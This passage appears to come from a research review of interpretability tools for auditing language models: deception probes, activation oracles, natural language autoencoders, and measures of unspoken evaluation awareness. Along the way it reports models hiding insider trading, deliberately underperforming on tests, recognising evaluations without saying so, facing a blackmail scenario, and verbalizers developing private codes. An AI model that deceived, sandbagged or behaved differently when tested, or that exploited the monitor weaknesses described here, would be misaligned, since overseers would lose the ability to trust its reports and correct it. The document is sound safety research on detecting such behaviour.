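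The statements in this data are all true, and the model did not write them. The label "deceptive" refers to an instruction to pretend, so the data contains no actual deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the design with 306 true facts. It excludes the system prompt from the probe's input, because the probe could otherwise just detect the word "deceptive". The activations in the reply can still carry information about that word, as they could in the pirate conversations.

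The original probe worked well in some realistic scenarios, with an AUROC above 0.96 at detecting a model that hid insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on a test. But when Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe of the same design on Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC was only 0.374 on one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, meaning it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

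The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, it truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag true statements as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. So how the researchers described deception affected performance far more than anything else they varied.

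Natarajan and colleagues also tried prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Choosing the best prompt for each of ten test sets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they needed the labelled answers to make that choice. A single prompt chosen in advance reached 0.721. An auditor who expects concealment and builds a probe for it may therefore do well if the guess is right, but a low score from that probe is little evidence about other kinds of deception.

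Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found evidence that many of these probes track whether the model is following instructions, whereas Natarajan and colleagues conclude that they detect an intention to deceive. In one of the tests, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, so the correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe based on honest and deceptive prompts had an AUROC of 0.170, which means it usually rated the wrong answer as more honest.

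The probe's score also depended on the system prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues collected false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, and correct answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. The probe scored 0.862 when each answer followed its original prompt, but 0.438 when both kinds of answer followed a character's prompt.

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the square-bracket test. The exception was built from the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" Its developers had found that it worked better with the labels reversed, so they counted activations resembling "No" as deceptive. An auditor who assumed that resembling "Yes" indicated deception would have interpreted the probe's scores backwards.

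Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions where the system prompt demands a wrong answer, so correct answers disobey it. The probe scored 0.976 on the characters' answers under a shared prompt and perfectly on the square-bracket test, though they had designed its training data with that problem in mind. They also labeled a flat-earther character's claims as lies, because the model contradicts those claims when it answers as an ordinary assistant. Someone looking for an intention to mislead might not count them as lies.

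### Why examples of strategic deception are hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to test deception probes. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A labeller therefore has to know the model's beliefs and goals, as well as whether its statement is true.

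It is hard to distinguish a plan from a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while poker players bluff because of what they expect their opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, a researcher would have to change what the other party believes and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

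Role-play is another source of doubt. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", which suggests that it was writing fiction. The reply would still count as dishonest under the benchmark's rules because it contradicts a fact in the prompt.

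A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini nearly always identified itself as Gemini again when asked to stop role-playing. Gemini may therefore have been sincere when it claimed to be Qwen in the first case, even though a labeller who knew its real name would call the claim a lie.

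In another case, a user claimed that a correct answer about viruses would help them build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The model gave the wrong answer on purpose, but it was hardly trying to deceive the user, since it openly explained what it was doing.

Labels based on a model's written reasoning require less of this guesswork, because a model sometimes writes that it intends to deceive. But Smith and colleagues note that every deceptive example would then contain such a statement, so a probe could succeed by detecting the statement. Such a probe might miss a model that deceives without writing about it.

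These arguments make published false-positive rates difficult to use. If a test set labels role-play as deception, a probe that flags role-play scores well on it, and an auditor who relies on that score will underestimate how many of the flags are false alarms. Deception probes may still work despite these arguments, and Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple cases might work on harder ones.

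### How the wording of a question changes the answer

A verbalizer can answer a question about any concept, but the question can suggest the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) measured how much the question's wording matters, using a puzzle. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

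Jo gave an activation oracle the activations from 16 runs in which the model recommended walking. They included the tokens of the recommendation itself, so this should have been easy. With the same activations each time, only the question changed:

| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
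| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The last question did best, but it also gives the oracle both possible answers. To find out how the oracle would answer without relevant information, Jo asked the same question about activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and philosophy. The oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases (83%). An auditor who suspected that a model was about to recommend driving would therefore usually have seen this confirmed, even when the activations had nothing to do with driving.

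"Walk" is the more informative answer because it came up in only 17% of the unrelated cases. In 10 of the 16 runs where the model recommended walking, the oracle answered "walk" just before the recommendation, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. But it also answered "walk" in five of the six runs where the model recommended driving. If those five are false positives, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the answer is slightly misleading. Jo suggests that the model initially leaned towards walking in those runs and switched to driving later. That is plausible, because most of its correct answers came after long written reasoning, but six runs are too few to confirm it.

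Default answers can also hide information that an oracle has. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an oracle that kept answering "No" when asked whether a response was sycophantic. Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it gave "Yes" a higher probability for sycophantic responses than for others, even when "No" was still more likely. Adding "somewhat" to such a question can change the accuracy by 20 percentage points while the AUROC stays fairly stable. An auditor can therefore learn more by comparing the probability of "Yes" across many transcripts, including some ordinary ones, than by reading a single answer.

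The order of the options matters too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asks an oracle the question about evaluation or deployment with the options in both orders and averages the scores.

Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each task in which an oracle had to uncover a model's secret, and used validation data to choose the better one. For one task they asked "What is the secret word in this text?", which presupposes that there is a secret word, as there was for the models they tested. Choosing a prompt on validation data is ordinary good practice because it keeps the final test separate. But it requires cases with known answers, and an auditor examining a new model has none. The obvious substitute is to keep whichever wording gives the most sensible answers, which will often be the answers the auditor expected.

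In another experiment, on models with harmful training data, they avoided this by asking one open question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", and not adjusting it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. In one case, they replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. They argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a pointed question. If a natural language autoencoder mentions that a user seems to be Russian, no question suggested it. An auditor using an oracle would have had to ask about it, and the answer could have been a guess.

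### Finding a pattern in what the tool returns

Even with the question removed, the auditor still has to interpret the result. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early example in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a language model from 2018, on a large collection of sentences, picked a neuron (one of the 768 numbers in an activation), and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

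The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have had a convincing but incomplete explanation. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

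They also measured how readily people find patterns. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but also in 14% of the sets of random sentences. In another 38% of the random sets, only one did. So a single reader could easily see a pattern where there was none.

The rate for random directions in the activations was 82%, about the same as for neurons. Finding a pattern was good evidence that the sentences were not selected at random, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 6, but it was no evidence that the neuron was special, because the ratio between neurons and random directions was about 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT grouping similar sentences together, so that the top sentences in almost any direction have something in common.

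Readers of natural language autoencoders have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises them to look for themes instead of trusting single claims, and to check findings by other methods. In line with this advice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text supported claims about its general theme more often than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. But a broad theme fits more hypotheses. "The model is being careful about this request" could describe a model that suspects it is being tested or one that is answering a medical question.

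### How Anthropic measured unspoken awareness of tests

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and they don't always mention it. They may then behave better than they would in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

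Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for signs of awareness in the activations of Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript and had a natural language autoencoder describe the activation at each one. Another language model, the grader, decided whether each description showed awareness of a test. If at least one of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as aware.

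Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was aware of a test in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding. The rate was under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai and 4% for real coding sessions (2 out of 50). Both of those coding sessions were about designing evaluations. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

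Auditors usually lack rates measured on real traffic, so the low rates here make this study more informative than most. They also matter because of the rule for counting transcripts. If the autoencoder wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a hundred, and these errors were independent, about 40% of transcripts would have at least one. The observed rates imply far fewer errors than that on ordinary conversations. But the study had only 50 coding sessions, so the true rate for those could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 14%.

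The gap between 26% and less than 1% shows that the measure separates test transcripts from real ones. To show that it detects the model's belief, the auditor would need to know how often it labels as a test a transcript that looks like one but that the model takes to be real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest by including real conversations flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which resemble safety tests. The rates there were also low, but the study had no such comparison for exam questions, where the false-positive rate could be much higher.

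The published examples show how difficult the grader's job was. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a set of hard science questions), but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Yet a model could recognise the style of a well-known benchmark without concluding that someone was testing it. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, which shows that it applied their interpretation consistently, but not that the interpretation was right.

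### Do more realistic prompts lower the rate?

Nobody can observe the model's belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect it. They had Claude rewrite the user prompts from eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate of measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

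The autoencoder mentioned tests less often after the text was rewritten, which counts against it mentioning them at a fixed rate whatever the input. But the rewriting changed the text's style as well as its realism, so an autoencoder that responded only to exam-style writing would also have mentioned tests less often.

Probes have had this problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from context as far as possible and finds that standard probes for evaluation awareness mostly track the structure of benchmark questions. This may be fixable. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a probe can detect context itself if format doesn't predict context in its training pairs.

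In another check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and fell when they subtracted the vector. This is good evidence that the autoencoder can put the concept into words when it is present, but weaker evidence about ordinary transcripts, where nobody has added the concept and the autoencoder might be responding to something else.

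The measure is claimed only to move in the same direction as the model's belief, so a rate of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it in its written reasoning, probably because a sample of 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

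*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to supply the missing labels by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. With a system prompt that reminded it of this identity, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 14.8% of answers to real users. The rate for real users rose to 62.1% when the prompt also described the conversation as an evaluation, so the symbol depends on more than format.

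Linear probes, activation oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words failed to predict the symbol reliably from earlier activations. The researchers did not test natural language autoencoders. The symbol is also an imperfect label, since it appeared in only 5% of answers to the harmful requests in the HarmBench safety test. It may mainly show that the model has recognised an exam question.

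### Making the answers less vague

Vague answers leave the auditor the most room for interpretation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an attempt to train oracles to be more specific, and suggests that the LatentQA questions may be partly responsible for the vagueness. Many of them ask about details of a long instruction that the activation may not contain, so an oracle can do best by guessing or staying general.

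The developers replaced these questions with new ones about the target model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a chain of thought, split it in two, and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The developers also gave activations from five neighbouring layers to the oracle at once and increased the strength of the inserted activations. Vagueness fell much more than hallucination.

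A language model still selects the questions an activation could plausibly answer, so the new data also depends on a labeller. The developers also tried rewarding specific and accurate answers directly, using another language model as the judge, but found no significant gains. They had trouble getting the judge to identify good answers.

More specific answers are useful only if they are right, and Jakkli and colleagues had found that oracles gave confident but false answers when pressed for details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* therefore includes a test that gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Even a reasonable-sounding answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if it would fit either context.

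In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims from autoencoders with a set of extensions, some of which use several layers and tokens. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing results worse.

An auditor can also ask an oracle the same question several times. On a task of finding a secret word, single answers from the improved oracles were correct 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but meant discarding about four fifths of the cases. This method removes errors that vary between attempts, but not default answers. An oracle that answers "drive" to a question about a recipe may well give the same answer ten times.

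## Does training without labels remove the labeller's expectations?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question, and most of its training uses no labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted such a tool because supervised tools can learn only from cases where researchers already know what an activation contains. Those cases are narrow, so an oracle trained on pirate impressions and film reviews has to generalise to whatever an auditor wants to know. Auditors also often understand a model's behaviour too vaguely to know what to ask. In one audit, an NLA's repeated mentions of Russian helped explain why a model had answered an English message in Russian, and the researchers find it hard to imagine what question to an oracle would have led them to that explanation.

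But an NLA's training starts with labels. Before the label-free stage, it learns from activations that are each paired with a short summary of the text that produced the activation. Claude writes these summaries without access to the activations.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed form. In an NLA, the compressed form is a short piece of English. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives an activation $h$ in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, $\hat{h}$. Training makes the average squared distance between the two as small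 as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2\big]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. If the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6), each number is off by 0.2, so the loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

To see whether 0.08 is good, they compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

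$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\big]}$$

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.4, the FVE here is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the real activation as its target. The verbalizer trains with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation (eight in the version by Bazzani and Mossing), and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Training then makes the descriptions that led to the smallest errors more likely, without any check on whether they are true.

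The two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Another possible shortcut is for the verbalizer to copy out the input text. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, but many training texts are too long to fit into a description.

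### Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking

The verbalizer wrote nonsense when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the reconstruction training from plain copies of the target model, so they added a warm-start stage before it. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's list from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list.

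One text about Korean history breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude predicts that the name must continue as "Joseon Dynasty" and describes the formal style and the story of a cabinet meeting. Claude inferred all this from the text, so the summary, like o1's answers about the pirate, is a well-informed guess about a model that Claude has not looked inside.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They used mostly web-style text for this stage, partly because Claude might have stronger preconceptions about what a chatbot is thinking during a conversation.

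The warm start has a lasting effect. It usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, about half the final value. During the later stage, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from departing far from how it wrote after the warm start, which keeps its text readable. At the end of training, the verbalizer still writes in Claude's style of short paragraphs with topic headings.

Some of the NLA's usefulness also seems to come from the warm start. On a test of classifying texts from their descriptions, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86% during the label-free stage, though it improved more on some other tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned verbalizers from different points in training into activation oracles, using Pan and colleagues' questions. A verbalizer trained only on Claude's summaries sometimes made a better oracle than one that had also had reconstruction training.

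### How many of the claims are true?

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the input text. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about specific details. False claims were usually related to the text. For the passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

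These figures cover only claims about the text. Nobody knows how often claims about the model's thinking are false.

The warm start is one likely cause of the false details. Claude could quote names and phrases from the text in front of it, so the verbalizer learned to include them in its descriptions. A single activation may not contain them, and the verbalizer then has to make them up. The oracle's training had a similar problem, because it never included a case where the right answer was that the activation lacked the information.

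Reconstruction training might have corrected this, because deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But the differences were noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout the Claude NLAs' training.

The rate rose on smaller models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters and found more unsupported claims and more badly written sentences as the FVE improved. The correlation between the FVE and an index of these two faults was between 0.78 and 0.96. Any two things that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes false claims, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to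 come with more of them.

They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. The descriptions were still informative. Another language model that read only the description correctly answered between 79% and 86% of classification questions about the text, and picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

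A description can be both informative and false. In one text, "Jonn Hart" is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. One of the retrained NLAs correctly described a passage that reveals somebody's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

### Swapping Claude's summaries for false ones

Reconstruction training might still correct wrong labels from the warm start. Denamganaï discusses an experiment that tested this. Two researchers used Anthropic's published code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the kind of summary that Claude wrote for each.

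In the simplest version, they added one sentence to the end of every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The Roman senator Cato was famous for ending his speeches this way, and Qwen almost certainly has no such opinion. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with the sentence. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reconstruction training, about an eighth of the total.

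They then asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the summaries, so that it would be harder to remove. One summary compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, and neither expressed any affection for it.

The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions. A sentence that is the same for every activation does not help the reconstructor rebuild any particular one, so the verbalizer does better by using those tokens for something else.

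In the most important version, the researchers asked Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. For example, when Claude summarized an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then compared the NLA trained on these false summaries with one trained on ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in both NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

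| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is objectively true, such as the claim that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs. They avoided "true" because it might suggest that the claim correctly describes the model's computation, which they could not check. Jacovi and Goldberg used "plausible" differently, for an explanation that convinces people, whether or not it is true.

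Reconstruction training almost eliminated the difference in FVE but did very little to make the claims more accurate, and the ordinary NLA's claims became less accurate. An auditor who had only the two FVE scores, 0.70 and 0.68, would have no reason to suspect that one NLA's claims were true about ten times as often as the other's.

Unlike the sentence about Carthage, a false claim can survive training because it can vary with the text. Suppose Claude had written "cats" for every passage about dogs and "dogs" for every passage about cats. Anyone reading the descriptions would get the animal wrong every time, but the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild the activations as well as it could from correct descriptions. Training would not correct the swap, because doing so would not improve the reconstruction.

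A labeller's expectations about a model are more like the swapped animals than the sentence about Carthage. If Claude expects a model to feel cautious about harmful requests, it will mention caution in summaries of harmful requests and leave it out elsewhere. The word "cautious" helps the reconstructor tell that an activation came from a harmful request, so training favours keeping the word whether or not the target model represents anything like caution.

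However, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false summaries, even when it invented everything else. The researchers also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A few accurate words about the last token may therefore account for most of the FVE.

The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Even the ordinary NLA was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, though the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61. A larger model might therefore recover better from bad summaries. Claude judged the claims against the text, so the 0.7% doesn't measure how many of them correctly described the activation.

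### Identifying an activation without describing it

Denamganaï explains these results by distinguishing two tasks. A description *identifies* an activation if it separates that activation from others, and *discriminates* if it favours a true account of that activation over a false one. Reconstruction training rewards identification, but it never compares two accounts of the same activation.

Denamganaï tested both abilities on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Since no human monitor was available at that scale, the reconstructor took the monitor's place. It turned each candidate description $c$ into an activation, and the candidate's score was the cosine similarity with the real one:

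$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(\text{AR}(c),\, h\big)$$

AR is the reconstructor, and a higher score means the two vectors point in more similar directions. This scoring method gives the NLA an advantage, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the score uses the real activation, which a human monitor would never see.

In each of 40 conversations, the NLA's description of the activation was compared with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons. Another language model then wrote altered versions of the NLA's descriptions, making one claim false and keeping the rest. For example, one description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Against these altered versions, the original won only 60.2% of the time (95% confidence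 interval 47% to 73%), which is compatible with guessing.

A false rival description that kept the original wording increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. So light rewording worsened the reconstruction more than the rival's false claims did.

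The 60.2% may be too low. The rival descriptions were false because they mentioned something absent from the conversation, but Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released NLA for the same model had no support in the text. If the original claim was also false, neither option was true and the reconstructor could not have done better than chance. When Denamganaï swapped words at random instead of deliberately making a claim false, the original won only about half the time, which is a weak sign that truth matters.

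In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this more directly by reversing claims one at a time and measuring the effect on the reconstruction. Reversing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA. That figure is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that matter: it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject and not on the details.

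Dingeto also found that the details were often missing from the activation. Probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. When the details are missing, a more faithful verbalizer would have to leave them out, because training can't teach it to read information that the activation doesn't contain.

An auditor can also learn the general subject of a text by reading it. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which one model's reconstructor used descriptions written by another model's verbalizer. The reconstruction got worse, losing the equivalent of about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the descriptions remained usable. Much of their content must therefore be information that the two models share, such as a summary of the input. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes an independently invented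 version of the NLA and reaches a similar conclusion. That version's outputs were often plausible, but they were "usually guesses about the context surrounding the activation".

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld make the same distinction within a single sentence, which describes a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and "is the model deciding to soften bad news". The part about the words identifies the state, while the part about softening bad news characterises it by saying what it does. If the reconstructor can find the activation from the first part alone, a false characterisation would score as well as a true one. They compare this to a witness whose description lets the police pick out a suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did that night.

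In practice, a false characterisation would probably change the score somewhat. If the description claimed that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the new words would change the rebuilt activation. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the score would then depend on how much the words changed the activation, not on whether they were true.

Researchers can, however, use the reconstructor to test a characterisation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model then stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse"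 or "house" about half the time.

This result doesn't depend on the reconstruction score, since the description could have failed the test. It shows that the words correspond to a direction that affects the rhyme. It doesn't settle whether the model had a plan about a rabbit, as the description suggests, because adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write "mouse" even without such a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with a prompt that rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention a new number. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model might respond to the edit as it would to a new instruction, so the result doesn't establish that the original state was a belief about rewards.

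### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing the reconstructor's task. In a standard NLA, the reconstructor makes a single guess, and the best guess depends only on the average of all the activations that fit the description. A description can therefore be informative without improving the score.

Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing north, south, east and west, each with length 1. A description that rules out north and south is useful, but east and west average to zero. For a description $z$, let $\mu(z)$ be the average of the activations that fit it. The smallest possible loss for a guess of length 1 is

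$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

This is 2 without the description, because all four directions average to zero, and it is still 2 with it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the real activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor uses the description to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the original could have pointed north or east. A description that rules out north now shows that it pointed east, and the verbalizer earns reward for it. The reward adds up this benefit over many levels of noise.

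Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on three models. "Correct answers" is how often another language model classified the text correctly from the description alone.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Correct answers, standard NLA | Correct answers, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
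| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on every model and lost almost none of the useful information about the text, but most of its claims were still unsupported. When the other language model had to predict whether the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA's descriptions were more helpful on Gemma but less helpful on Qwen and Apertus.

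Flow-NLA also trains first on written summaries. After this warm start, its rate of unsupported claims stayed about the same or fell, while the standard method's rose by up to 11 percentage points. So part of the improvement may come from staying closer to the summaries. That makes the descriptions more accurate about the text, but it doesn't remove the labeller's ideas about what a model would be thinking.

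A tool could score perfectly on support from the text just by summarising the text. Bazzani and Mossing therefore include questions whose answers the text doesn't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. They also ask the target model the same questions directly, in 32 different wordings, to check whether the NLA reveals something the model can't or won't report.

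### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. The method, decodability supervision, adds small linear classifiers to one of the target model's layers while the model is still training. Each one has to predict a chosen fact about the text, such as whether a particular word has appeared recently. The model then learns to predict text and to keep those facts readable at the same time:

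$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{text}} + w\, L_{\text{classifiers}}$$

The weight $w$ determines how much the second goal matters.

Dingeto first tried this on artificial stories built from a template, so every fact was known. With an ordinary target model, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs, with the reconstructor relying on particular wordings even though their content was false. A separately trained reconstructor hardly used these wordings, which suggests that they were a convention between the original pair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for this problem in the Claude NLAs and found little sign of it. With decodability supervision, the codes disappeared and the verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time.

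On Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, the gain was smaller. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained a new NLA to read the model. About 44% of the NLA's statements that one of the words had appeared were correct, compared with 6% for an ordinary model. New linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80. The extra training raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.010, which was not distinguishable from zero.

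Dingeto used the probes to check the verbalizer's claims because the probes were more reliable. They ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the ordinary model. When an adversary edited a description to contain a false word while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible, the AUROC was still 0.952, but on the ordinary model it fell to 0.508.

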